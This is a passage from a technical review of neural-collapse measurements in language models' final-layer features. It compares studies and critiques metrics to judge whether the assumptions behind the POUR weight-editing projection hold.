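Dividing each part by the sum of all three gives unitless shares. For example, put four equally common tokens on a line with means at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and give each a within-token variance of 4. If the two on the left form one category and the two on the right another, the parts are 4, 0.25 and 1, or 76%, 5% and 19%. Pairing the first token with the third and the second with the fourth swaps the last two shares but leaves the within-token share at 76%. The within-token share is the most dependable of the three because regrouping the tokens doesn't change it. All three shares give more weight to common tokens.

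*Structure Before Collapse* uses a related ratio for concept groups. It divides the trace of $\Sigma_W$ by the trace of $\Sigma_B$, then divides the result by the value expected of a simplex ETF. The paper warns that this score is less reliable for comparing models with different feature dimensions.

### Why the average angle proves so little

NC2 requires the class means, measured from the global mean, to have equal lengths and equal angles. The standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average is a suitable measure of how equal the lengths are. Wu and Papyan took logarithms of the lengths before computing this ratio, which makes the result depend on scale. Lengths of 2 and 4 give 0.33, while lengths of 200 and 400 give 0.06, even though the longer vector is twice as long as the shorter one in both cases. The standard deviation of the logarithms, without the division, doesn't depend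 on scale.

For the angles, it seems natural to average the cosines over all pairs and compare the result with the simplex value, $-1/(C-1)$. Abrahao proves that this comparison is nearly empty. Take any $K$ vectors and subtract their average from each, which gives vectors $\tilde v_1,\dots,\tilde v_K$ that sum to zero. If these all have length $r$, the calculation that gave the simplex its angle applies to their mean cosine $q$:

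$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k \tilde v_k\Big\|^2 = Kr^2 + K(K-1)\,r^2 q .$$

The mean cosine must therefore be exactly $-1/(K-1)$, whatever the individual angles are.

Two pairs of identical classes make the point. Put classes 1 and 2 at (1, 0) and classes 3 and 4 at (−1, 0). The vectors have length 1 and sum to zero. Among the six pairs, two have cosine 1 and four have cosine −1, so the mean is

$$\frac{2\cdot 1+4\cdot(-1)}{6} = -\frac13 ,$$

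the simplex value for four classes. But this network cannot tell class 1 from class 2. If we removed class 1 with POUR's formula, the projection would delete the first coordinate and send all four classes to the origin.

Abrahao's earlier version made this mistake. It reported a mean cosine of about −0.10 for ten categories, close to the ideal −0.111, as evidence of a simplex, but random groupings of the same class means scored as well or better. When categories differ in size and the center is an average over occurrences, the exact identity holds for a weighted average of the inner products, and the plain mean cosine only approximates the simplex value.

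The same problem affects POUR's evidence, although this is an inference from the identity and neither paper draws it. Le and colleagues support their premise by showing that the mean angle between head rows almost matches the ideal. For any $C$ vectors $u_c$ of length 1, the mean cosine is

$$-\frac{1}{C-1} + \frac{\|\sum_c u_c\|^2}{C(C-1)} ,$$

so it measures only how nearly the vectors cancel when added. Averaging angles instead of cosines changes the result somewhat (in the two-pair example, the mean angle is 120 degrees and the ideal about 109), but the difference is small when most pairs are close to a right angle. A near-ideal mean angle is therefore what we would expect from any head whose rows have similar lengths and sum to roughly zero. The plots that Le and colleagues provide also show how the angles are distributed, and the width of those distributions is better evidence than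 the mean.

The spread of the cosines does distinguish a simplex from other arrangements. One version, which Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) list in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, is the average distance from the ideal value:

$$A = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c\ne c'}\left|\cos(\mu_c-\bar\mu,\;\mu_{c'}-\bar\mu)+\frac{1}{C-1}\right| .$$

It is 0 for a simplex and 0.89 for the two pairs. The standard deviation of the cosines serves the same purpose. Dividing it by the mean cosine, as Wu and Papyan do, is worse because centering keeps the mean near zero, where small changes in the mean can dominate the ratio. The spread is worth computing for the head rows as well as the class means, because differences in the rows' overlaps change a prediction when we project one row out.

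Even when the spread of cosines is small, a few pairs can have much larger cosines than the rest. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosines between randomly chosen directions have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The TinyStories experiments use a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. That many random directions would form over 400 million pairs, and the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.18. Someone planning to remove one token should therefore also check the extremes among its row's inner products with every other row.

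### Alignment with the head

The usual measure of NC3 is the cosine between each head row and its centered class mean:

$$a_c = \frac{w_c\cdot(\mu_c-\bar\mu)}{\|w_c\|\,\|\mu_c-\bar\mu\|} .$$

The cosine $a_c$ should be 1 for every class, so the lowest values matter as well as the average. Adding the same vector to every head row can change every $a_c$ without affecting predictions, because it shifts all the logits by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Subtracting the average row from each head row before computing the cosine removes this ambiguity. For POUR, the cosine with the original row also matters, because the formula projects out that row.

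In full collapse the head rows sum to zero, which is easy to check from the weights alone. Zhao and colleagues show that the result of this check depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The gradients for the head rows always sum to zero, because any probability the model gives to one class must come from the others. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), only weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, changes the sum of the rows, so the sum falls exponentially to zero whether or not the network collapses. Adam and AdamW rescale the update for each weight separately, which breaks the cancellation. Adam includes weight decay in the gradient before rescaling, while AdamW applies it separately. For a simplified form of AdamW, with the features held fixed in a simplex, Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum settles above zero.

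They also trained about 3,900 small image classifiers. In the AdamW run with the best head alignment, within-class variance fell by more than 99.5% from its starting value, and the error in the simplex geometry of the class means fell by 82%. Both reductions matched or exceeded those under SGD. But the misalignment between head rows and class means fell by only 65%, compared with 91% under SGD, and the sum of the head rows grew. A network can thus pass the tests for NC1 and NC2 but fail the test for NC3. This matters for language models because Abrahao measured ones trained with AdamW.

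For NC4, the measure is the share of $N$ held-out contexts on which the head and the nearest-mean rule choose the same token:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_c\,(w_c^\top h_i+b_c)=\arg\min_c\|h_i-\mu_c\|\right] .$$

Wu and Papyan save computation by expanding the squared distance as $\|h\|^2+\|\mu_c\|^2-2h^\top\mu_c$. The first term is the same for every class, so one matrix multiplication compares a context with the whole vocabulary. High agreement doesn't imply high accuracy, since both rules can choose the same wrong token. Common tokens also dominate the average. In the image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues found high agreement whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other three properties, and left NC4 out of their main analysis.

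### Null models

None of these measures reaches its ideal value in practice, and no accepted threshold separates collapse from its absence. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each score with its value before training and with the best value from any of their runs. An untrained network is one null model, a comparison case that lacks the structure in question. Other null models keep more of the real data's properties and so rule out more explanations.

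Shuffling is the most common control. If categories are meaningful, their members should lie closer together than the members of random groups of the same sizes. Abrahao found that random groups scored 20 to 31 times worse than k-means clusters on the smaller sample of tokens and 703 to 865 times worse on the larger one. Gaps this large can arise without meaningful categories, because k-means also divides data that has no real clusters into compact groups. If we split 560 points from a single bell curve at the middle, the CDNV of the two halves is about 0.14. Two random halves have almost the same mean, so their CDNV is around 140, roughly a thousand times worse, and it grows as we add points.

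To correct for this, Abrahao generated random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real class means and ran the same comparison. The random points gave ratios of 12 to 25 on the smaller sample and 458 to 769 on the larger one. The ratios for the real data were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large, which reduces a claim of several hundredfold to less than twofold. This comparison may underestimate the learned structure, because the random points copy the directions in which the real classes differ.

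Testing for an effect of word frequency requires a separate null model. In all 14 models in Abrahao's study, more frequent categories have centers nearer the overall mean, with an average correlation of −0.61 between frequency and distance. Frequent tokens also lie nearer the mean individually, so any grouping would show some of this pattern. Shuffling category labels only among tokens of similar frequency still gave a correlation of −0.44, about 70% of the original.

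To show that training creates a simplex, researchers must find geometry closer to a simplex than a null model predicts. Someone editing weights who wants to apply a proof needs only to know that the geometry is present, because near-equal angles that arise by chance work as well as learned ones.

A data error can make the results wrong despite all of these precautions. Abrahao tracked how the geometry changed during training by loading saved copies of each model. For Pythia-2.8B, the loading software returned the final model all eight times without an error message, and the only sign of the problem was that the results were perfectly flat. Abrahao later downloaded 14 saved copies of another model, OLMo-2, to separate folders and compared fingerprints of the weights to confirm that they differed. The same check would catch an editing experiment that compares a model with itself.

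| Measure | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| CDNV | How tight classes are relative to the distance between them | Rare tokens look collapsed; an extra power of distance creates false trends |
| Variance shares | How much variance lies at each level, comparable across models | The two category shares depend on the grouping |
| Spread of lengths | Whether class means or head rows are equally long | Taking logarithms before dividing by the mean makes it depend on scale |
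| Mean cosine or angle | Whether the vectors nearly cancel | Close to ideal for any centered vectors of similar length |
| Spread of cosines | Whether angles are nearly equal overall | Small for random directions in high dimensions; hides the worst pairs |
| Class-mean to head-row cosine | Whether a row can stand in for its class mean | Changes if every row shifts by the same vector |
| Nearest-mean agreement | Whether the nearest-mean rule reproduces the model's choices | High whenever training accuracy is near 100%; common tokens dominate |

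## What has been measured at the last layer of language models

Most of the evidence on collapse in language models comes from two studies. In 2024, Wu and Papyan trained small models from scratch to see which properties of collapse strengthen as models grow. In July 2026, Abrahao published measurements of 14 existing models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Wu and Papyan emphasize progress toward collapse, while Abrahao finds very little of it. But they used different measures, and their results conflict less than they seem to.

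### Trends in models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan did the first systematic study of neural collapse in language models. They built transformers in 30 sizes, from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, by combining six widths (64 to 1,024 dimensions) with five depths (1 to 12 layers). They trained each size for one, three and ten passes over TinyStories, about 470 million tokens per pass, and repeated the runs with weaker and stronger weight decay. They counted each of the 29,233 tokens that occur in the stories as a class. TinyStories suits small models because it is built from about 1,500 words that a child might use. Their models struggled to write coherent sentences when they tried WikiText-103 instead.

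| Measure | Trend in the TinyStories models |
|---|---|
| Within-class variance (NC1) | Fell, more with width than with depth |
| Variation in the lengths of class means (NC2) | Fell, then leveled off in deep, well-trained models |
| Variation in pairwise overlap (NC2) | Rose with width and depth |
| Even spread over a sphere (a relaxed NC2) | Improved consistently |
| Cosine between class means and head rows (NC3) | Rose with training, but showed no clear trend with size |
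| Variation in that cosine | Fell with width, but rose with depth in longer-trained models |
| Nearest-mean agreement (NC4) | Rose with size and training |

The models with stronger weight decay showed the same patterns and came closer to collapse.

Features can move toward collapse and still be far from it. If a class's variance falls tenfold, from forty times the squared distance between class means to four times, the features still spread well beyond the distance between the means. POUR's proof depends on the final value rather than the trend. Wu and Papyan considered full collapse highly improbable under the conditions of language modeling.

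### How much variance lies within a token

Abrahao measured the level directly, by splitting the variance of the features into three shares. The models came from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and the text came from Wikipedia. In 13 of the 14 models, 79–91% of the variance lay among contexts with the same next token. Differences between tokens of the same category accounted for 4–13%, and differences between categories for 4–12%. Eight of the models show the range:

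| Model | Within token | Token identity | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

These figures cover only the 500 or so most common tokens. Abrahao repeated the measurement with about 25,000 tokens on eight of the models, and the shares barely changed. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the within-token share fell from 88.5% to 87.4%.

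GPT-2 XL is the exception, with 28% of its variance between categories. That does not bring it closer to a simplex, because its category centers lie almost along a single line, and ten points on a line cannot be at equal angles to one another.

The between-category share did not change consistently with model size. It tended to fall with size in Pythia (seven models) and Qwen2.5 (three) and to rise in GPT-2 (four), where the unusual XL model is also the largest. None of these correlations is strong evidence, because each family has so few models. Across a hundredfold range of sizes, larger models showed no sign of approaching NC1.

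*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements of image classifiers from 2020. Within-class variance was about a ten-thousandth of between-class variance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but exceeded between-class variance on a reduced version of the much harder ImageNet. In Abrahao's 13 typical language models, within-token variance is roughly 4 to 11 times everything else combined. The two ratios are computed slightly differently, but the gap between language models and MNIST is far too large for that to matter.

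This rules out the claim in POUR's theorem that features of the removed class shrink to the origin. In a model with 84% of its variance within tokens, the class mean accounts for about 16% of a typical feature's squared length, measured from the overall average. Even under the generous assumption that the head row points exactly along the class mean, the projection deletes only that part and whatever spread lies along the same direction. The edited model will therefore not guess evenly among the retained tokens. It will still favor words that fit the context, which is probably the better outcome for a language model, but the theorem does not predict which words.

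### Reconciling the two studies

The studies differ most in how they measured variance. Wu and Papyan used the scale-dependent variant of CDNV, so some or all of the improvement in the TinyStories models could be due to their class means getting longer with width and training.

A rough calculation suggests that the two studies found similar levels of within-class variance. For their best-trained model, Wu and Papyan report averages of 0.000177 for the variant and about 107 for the length of a class mean. If both figures use the same units and most class means are nearly perpendicular, a typical squared distance between two means is $2\times107^2$, or about 23,000. Multiplying this by 0.000177 gives a standard CDNV of about 4. Within-class variance would then make up nearly 90% of the total, which is inside Abrahao's range. The calculation is accurate only to an order of magnitude because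 it treats every pair of tokens as typical, but it shows that the variant can be tiny even when classes are very loose.

The averages also weight tokens differently. Wu and Papyan gave every pair of tokens equal weight, while Abrahao's shares give more weight to common tokens and leave out rare ones. If a model's rare tokens became more tightly clustered, Wu and Papyan's average would improve but Abrahao's shares would hardly change.

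CDNV also depends on the text used to measure it. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured standard CDNV in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The same pretrained BERT scored 0.34, 0.92 and 1.31 over its whole vocabulary on three different datasets. Because the choice of text alone can change the value nearly fourfold, results from studies that use different texts are not directly comparable.

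Finally, most of the TinyStories models were smaller than the smallest model Abrahao measured, so variance could fall with size among very small models and then level off.

### Changing the architecture

The split between within-class and between-class variance is not fixed by the data alone. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, altered it by changing how attention works. An attention layer contains several heads that operate in parallel. (These are unrelated to the output head.) For each position in the text, an ordinary attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it can see. If $P$ holds the weights, $X$ the vectors and $A$ the head's learned matrices, the head adds $PXA$ to the hidden states. A Laplacian head adds

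$$(I-P)XA$$

instead, which is the difference between each vector and its weighted average. Depending on the signs that $A$ learns, this can pull vectors toward their average or push them away from it. The change adds no parameters.

Zhang and Papyan trained models of 135 million, 477 million and 1.45 billion parameters, converting between none and all of the attention heads in each layer. They treated each next token as a class. As they converted more heads, the between-class share of variance rose and the within-class share fell. Prediction also improved slightly. In the largest model, the loss on held-out text fell from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte, or just under 1%.

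This result is less vulnerable to the scale problem than the TinyStories trends are, because shares have no units and the compared models had the same width, data and training recipe. The design also did not guarantee the result, because a Laplacian head evens out differences within one text, whereas the contexts that precede a given token come from many texts.

But the evidence covers only NC1. In image classifiers with the same modification, Zhang and Papyan saw the clusters move toward a simplex. For language models, they report the variance split and leave open what arrangement the features should take. They also measured in the second-to-last block of layers, and Abrahao's measurements come from one layer before the end. Of the three studies, only Wu and Papyan's examined the exact vectors that the output matrix multiplies. An editor could not apply the modification to an existing model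 without retraining it, so it mainly matters to people choosing which model to train.

### Lengths and angles

NC2 requires class means to have equal lengths, but those of the TinyStories models do not. In the best-trained model, Wu and Papyan list fifteen tokens with several meanings, such as "bank" and "spring". Thirteen of them have class means closer to the center than the average token. The class mean of "wave" has a length of 44 and that of "match" 115, a ratio of 2.6. The lengths reportedly become more equal as the models are scaled up, but this result is hard to interpret because the measure depends on the overall size of the vectors.

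Wu and Papyan's two measures of angle moved in opposite directions. The first starts from the cosine $q$ between two centered class means. Its average fell to about 0.001, which centering alone would nearly ensure. The variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose with size. Wu and Papyan suggest that overlap became concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. The variation could also have risen because the mean shrank faster than the standard deviation.

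The second measure tests whether the class means spread evenly over a sphere, a condition that any number of classes can meet. It uses the logarithm of the inverse distance between class means scaled to length 1. For two such vectors $u$ and $u'$,

$$\log\frac{1}{\|u-u'\|} = -\tfrac12\log(2-2q) \approx -0.35+\frac{q}{2}\qquad\text{when } q \text{ is small.}$$

For nearly perpendicular vectors, this measure therefore gives almost the same information as the cosine. But its average stays near −0.35 instead of approaching zero, so dividing by the average does not inflate the result. The angles may well have become more equal as the models grew, with only the first measure suggesting otherwise.

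Among token categories, Abrahao found no structure in the angles beyond what word frequency would produce.

An even spread of head rows is not enough for the projection proof. If all the rows have the same length, projecting out token $u$ changes a retained token's logit by $-q\,z_u$, where $q$ is now the cosine between the two tokens' rows and $z_u$ is the removed token's logit. Suppose $z_u$ is 20. A retained token whose row has a cosine of 0.03 with the removed row loses 0.6 relative to one whose row is perpendicular, which cuts its odds against that token by almost half. Cosines of this size are typical for random directions in 1,024 dimensions, so even a nearly ideal spread leaves differences that can change a close prediction. These differences matter most when the removed token was a strong candidate.

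These calculations need the head rows, while the published angles are between class means. The two sets of angles would match if NC3 held.

### Alignment with the head

NC3, the alignment of class means with head rows, is the least supported property. Wu and Papyan conclude that their models fail to achieve it, and adding width or depth did not reliably help. In wider models, though, the cosine between row and mean varied less from token to token.

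Even alignment is of little use to someone applying POUR. If every head row had a cosine of 0.3 with its class mean, the alignment would be even, but projecting out a row would leave $\sqrt{1-0.3^2}$, or 95%, of the length of the class mean. The token's own logit would go to zero, but most of the token's representation would remain.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. They compared the original model with three versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce gender bias, using 425 gender-related words. Variance, spread and nearest-mean prediction changed in different directions, and only the evenness of alignment improved in all three. The standard deviation of the cosines fell from 0.096 to 0.070 in one version and by less than 0.01 in the other two. Over the whole vocabulary, evenness improved in two versions and worsened in the third. The evidence shows a small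 gain in one relaxed property on a small set of words, although the paper's title describes the debiased models as collapsed.

Xu and colleagues then added the spread of these cosines to the training loss as a penalty. All three debiased models showed a weaker preference for stereotyped sentences, with little change in language ability. As with the Laplacian heads, this shows that training choices can affect the geometry, but not that they can align a language model's head rows with its class means, which POUR requires.

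### Agreement with the nearest mean

In the TinyStories models, the head and the nearest-mean rule chose the same token far more often than chance would predict, though this is a very weak test with 29,233 tokens to choose from. Agreement was higher in larger and longer-trained models. At some depths, however, agreement levelled off or declined as width increased, until the models had trained for longer.

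POUR's theorem shows that the nearest-mean rule is optimal after the projection, so it describes an edited model only on contexts where the head's prediction matches that rule's. High agreement between the two would make the theorem apply more widely, but the variance and alignment conditions of neural collapse would still fail. The rule is also optimal only if each class spreads equally in every direction. Zhang and Papyan's measurements make that doubtful, since the variance within a text is much larger in some directions than in others.

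### Is collapse linked to better prediction?

Larger and longer-trained models predict better and also score better on most collapse measures, so scale alone could explain why the two are correlated. To control for scale, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of a two-layer, 768-dimensional model that differed only in the order of the training text. $R^2$ is the fraction of the variation in validation loss explained by a linear fit to each property. The $p$-value estimates how often random reshuffling would produce a relation as strong.

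| Property | $R^2$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variance (NC1) | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths (NC2) | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles (NC2) | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread over the sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment with head rows (NC3) | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Evenness of alignment | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| Nearest-mean agreement (NC4) | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Five of the seven properties pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but only three pass the stricter threshold of about 0.007, which is more appropriate for seven tests. The two that fail it are variance and equal angles. Alignment is related to loss here although it did not improve with width, while evenness did improve with width but is unrelated to loss.

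The copies share a width, so differences in vector length probably distort this comparison less than the one across model sizes. The comparison supports a real link between some collapse properties and prediction, at least in one small model trained for a single pass. But the same correlation could appear whether all 21 models were near collapse or far from it, so it does not help decide whether the proof applies.

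### Models fine-tuned for a few labels

Collapse should be more likely when a developer fine-tunes a language model to sort texts into a few categories, because a simplex of two or three classes fits easily in the last layer's feature space, most texts have one correct label, and training can continue after the training error reaches zero. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this with BERT-Base on two tasks: labelling online comments as toxic or not, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

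In one study, researchers expected to find collapse because it was part of their explanation for why retraining only a network's last layer can improve accuracy on underrepresented groups. The NC1 measure dropped in the first few epochs, then stayed roughly level, and had not approached zero after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out text stayed within a factor of ten of each other. Two image classifiers in the study behaved the same way.

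This is evidence against assuming collapse in a fine-tuned model, but it may not describe the features that matter for an edit. BERT-Base has 768 dimensions per position, while the features that Hill and colleagues list for the toxicity task have 168,960, exactly the size of 220 positions joined together. A BERT classifier's head usually takes a single summary vector as input, and that vector could collapse while the vectors at other positions still varied with the wording of the text. Hill and colleagues also estimated NC1 from only three random vectors. With two labels, the class means differ along just one direction, so such an estimate can easily be wrong by a large fraction of its value, although not by enough to hide a fall of several orders of magnitude.

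A classifier with few labels is therefore the most promising place to apply POUR's proof to a language model, but the proof's premises may not hold there. Checking them takes little work, since there are only two or three class means and head rows to compare.

### Models without measurements

No published measurements of token-level collapse appear to exist for instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, or for any model above 7 billion parameters. Wu and Papyan excluded instruction tuning from their study, and Abrahao lists both groups as unmeasured. The lack of a size trend up to 6.9 billion parameters is weak evidence that larger models also keep most of their variance within tokens. These studies provide no similar evidence about instruction tuning, because none of them compared a model before and after it. Computing Abrahao's variance shares requires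 only running the model on sample text and recording its hidden states, so anyone who can edit a model's weights can do this first.

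## Why next-token prediction keeps classes spread out

In most language models measured so far, the bulk of the variance is among contexts with the same next token. Much of this variance follows from the task, because a language model must give a probability to every token, and two contexts with the same next token often require different probabilities for the alternatives. Too little training could also contribute.

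### Contexts that share a next token

Suppose that after "She stirred some milk into her", the next word is "coffee" 60% of the time and "tea" 30% of the time. After "He ground fresh beans for his", it is "coffee" 60% of the time and "tea" only 0.3%. Both contexts belong to the class "coffee", but a model cannot give them the same feature and predict both correctly. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a correct feature $h$ must satisfy

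$$(w_{\text{coffee}}-w_{\text{tea}})^\top h=\log\frac{p_{\text{coffee}}}{p_{\text{tea}}} .$$

The right-hand side is log 2 ≈ 0.7 for the milk and log 200 ≈ 5.3 for the beans, a difference of 4.6. If the difference between the two head rows has length 1.5, the two features must be at least 4.6/1.5 ≈ 3.1 apart. Training cannot bring them closer without making a prediction less accurate or lengthening the head rows.

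Ambiguity also pulls class means together. A transformer computes the same feature every time it reads the same context, so the feature for the milk sentence counts toward the class mean of "coffee" on some occasions and of "tea" on others. Take two equally common contexts and two tokens. The first token follows the first context with probability $p$ and the second context with probability $1-p$, and the second token follows in all other cases. If the two features are at distance 1, the class means are $2p-1$ apart and each class has variance $p(1-p)$, so

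$$\text{CDNV}=\frac{p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

| $p$ | CDNV | Share of variance within tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 96% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.14 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4% |

Moving the two features further apart would multiply the variance and the squared distance by the same factor, so a perfect model has these scores wherever it puts the features. The classes collapse only as $p$ approaches 1, when the context determines the token.

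Experiments on synthetic data give direct evidence that transformers encode distributions in their features. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used sequences generated by a process with hidden states. For such a process, one can calculate the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state after seeing a given sequence. In one process these probabilities formed a fractal pattern, and a linear projection of the trained model's final residual stream closely reproduced it.

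Different contexts keep separate features even when they lead to the same prediction. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives different prompts different final features after any finite number of training steps. They also placed 10,000 Wikipedia passages before the unfinished sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", which three models completed with "dog" every time. At the last layer, the closest two features were 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B, 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini. The features therefore do not merge exactly, but collapse only requires them to become close relative to the distances between class means, and the experiment did not measure those distances.

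### Which contexts do collapse together

The theory in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* predicts which contexts should end up with similar features. Zhao and colleagues used an unconstrained features model, a simplified theory that treats each context's feature as a free vector and optimizes it together with the head rows. It ignores how a transformer would compute the feature. Call the tokens that ever come after a context in the training data its followers. As the loss approaches its minimum, the matrix of logits splits into two parts:

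$$Z\approx Z_{\text{prob}}+\rho\,Z_{\text{set}},\qquad \rho\to\infty .$$

The first part stays finite and gives the followers their correct relative probabilities, through the same log-ratio equation as in the coffee example. The second part separates followers from all other tokens by giving a context's followers equal logits and every other token a logit at least 1 lower. Among the matrices that do this, it has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which favors simple patterns. It depends on which tokens can follow a context, but not on how often they do.

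Since $\rho$ grows without limit, the second part eventually determines the directions of the features. Contexts that can be followed by the same set of words therefore converge to the same direction, even if the probabilities of those words differ. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. The milk and beans contexts would converge if exactly the same words could follow both. The finite part of the logits would still keep "tea" at 30% in one and 0.3% in the other. If "tea" never followed the beans, the two contexts would keep different directions even if they had the same most likely word.

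A symmetric case shows how this differs from ordinary neural collapse. Let there be four tokens and six contexts, each with a different pair of followers. Zhao and colleagues prove that the head rows then form a simplex ETF, $v_1,\dots,v_4$, and that each feature points along the sum of its two followers' rows. If both followers are equally likely, the class of token 1 contains the features $v_1+v_2$, $v_1+v_3$ and $v_1+v_4$ in equal numbers. Because the four rows sum to zero, the class mean is

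$$\frac{3v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4}{3}=\frac{2}{3}\,v_1 .$$

The class means therefore form a simplex and line up with the head rows, as NC2 and NC3 require, but the features do not shrink to their class means. Two thirds of the variance remains within token classes, and the CDNV is 0.75.

Removing token 1 with POUR's projection changes the feature of the context that tokens 1 and 2 can follow from $v_1+v_2$ to the part of $v_2$ perpendicular to $v_1$. The logits become 8/9 for token 2, −4/9 for tokens 3 and 4, and 0 for the removed token. The edited model therefore predicts token 2, the other token that can follow this context. Under POUR's theorem, the feature would instead be at the origin, and the model would guess evenly among the remaining tokens. In this case, the variance that violates the theorem's premise lets the model predict a sensible alternative.

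Real language is much less symmetric. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on about 400 distinct five-word contexts from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 104 words, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The similarities between features closely matched the theory. For example, "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar features because similar words follow them. The head rows grouped by grammar, with verbs near verbs and adjectives near adjectives, so they did not form a simplex, even though the model had more dimensions than words and trained almost to the minimum loss.

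Full-sized language models usually satisfy neither of the two conditions the theory requires, so subspace collapse is at most a tendency in them. They have far more tokens than dimensions, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current models do not reach the minimum loss.

### The information floor

Abrahao derives a lower bound on how much features must vary when the choice between two tokens depends on context. Take a category containing only tokens $a$ and $b$, and consider the contexts in which one of them comes next. The bound is

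$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I}{R^2}.$$

- $D$ is the average squared distance of the features from their overall mean in this category.
- $q$ is the model's probability of $a$ in a given context, assuming that the next token is $a$ or $b$. Its average over contexts is $\bar q$.
- $I$ is the information that the context provides about the choice. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $\bar q$, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.
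- $R$ is an upper limit on the length of $u=w_a-w_b$, the difference between the head rows.

The proof has three steps.

1. If context provides information, the probabilities must vary. For two outcomes, the divergence is at most $(q-\bar q)^2/(\bar q(1-\bar q))$. Averaging over contexts gives $\mathrm{Var}(q)\ge\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$.
2. If the probabilities vary, so must the logit difference $u^\top h$. The logistic function turns this difference into $q$, and its slope is never more than 1/4. Therefore $\mathrm{Var}(u^\top h)\ge 16\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$.
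3. If the logit difference varies, so must the features. The variance along $u$ cannot exceed $\|u\|^2$ times the total variance, so $R^2D\ge\mathrm{Var}(u^\top h)$.

For example, let $a$ have a probability of 90% in half the contexts and 10% in the other half. Then $\bar q=0.5$ and $I=0.368$ nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). With $R=1$, the floor is $16\times0.25\times0.368=1.47$. The logit difference is $\log 9$ in half the contexts and $-\log 9$ in the rest, so its variance is 4.83. The actual minimum for $D$ is therefore about three times the floor. The first two steps of the derivation each weaken the bound by a little under a factor of two. The third doesn't weaken it if the features vary only along $u$, but can weaken it by a factor of hundreds if they vary equally in hundreds of directions.

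If one token is more common than the other in every context, then $I=0$ and the floor vanishes, because the head can express a fixed preference without any variation in the features. The floor also shrinks as the head rows get longer, falling from 1.47 to 0.015 with $R=10$.

Abrahao's title, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, is stronger than this result. $D$ includes the distance between the two tokens' class means, so it can be large even if each class has shrunk to a point. If context always determined whether $a$ or $b$ came next, a network could collapse each token's class to a point and still satisfy the bound by keeping the two means apart. The bound does prevent a category from shrinking to a point when context affects which of its tokens comes next. Showing that individual tokens' classes cannot collapse also requires contexts that leave the next token ambiguous, as in the two-context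 example.

The proof also covers only categories of two tokens. Abrahao conjectures a version for larger categories, whose constant would shrink roughly with the square of the number of tokens. With about 500 tokens, the floor on spread would be some ten thousand to a hundred thousand times weaker than with two, and Abrahao treats it as showing only that some spread must exist.

### What the tests found

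Abrahao tested the floor on GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B by comparing the variance of the logit difference with $16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$ for the dominant pair of tokens in each category, 286 pairs in all. This test covers the first two steps of the proof but does not measure $D$. The inequality held for every pair, as it had to, because both sides are computed from the same logits and the steps are valid for any logits. The result therefore mainly confirms that the calculation was correct.

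The median variance was 21 times its floor, partly because the information in a choice between two tokens cannot exceed log 2. That caps the floor at 2.8, while a confident model's logit differences can be arbitrarily large. The floor is therefore a poor guide to how much a real model's features spread.

A second test examined identity dispersion, the spread of the tokens' class means within a category. For each category, Abrahao estimated conditional information, which is how much the context reduces uncertainty about which of the category's tokens comes next. Categories with more conditional information tended to have more identity dispersion in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories, with rank correlations from 0.39 to 0.85. The weakest correlations came from groupings with only ten categories.

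Several checks make a coincidence unlikely:

- With 50 categories per model, identity dispersion correlated at 0.62–0.85 with conditional information but only at 0.27–0.36 with entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are regardless of context.
- The relation held when Abrahao estimated the information from word counts instead of the model's own probabilities.
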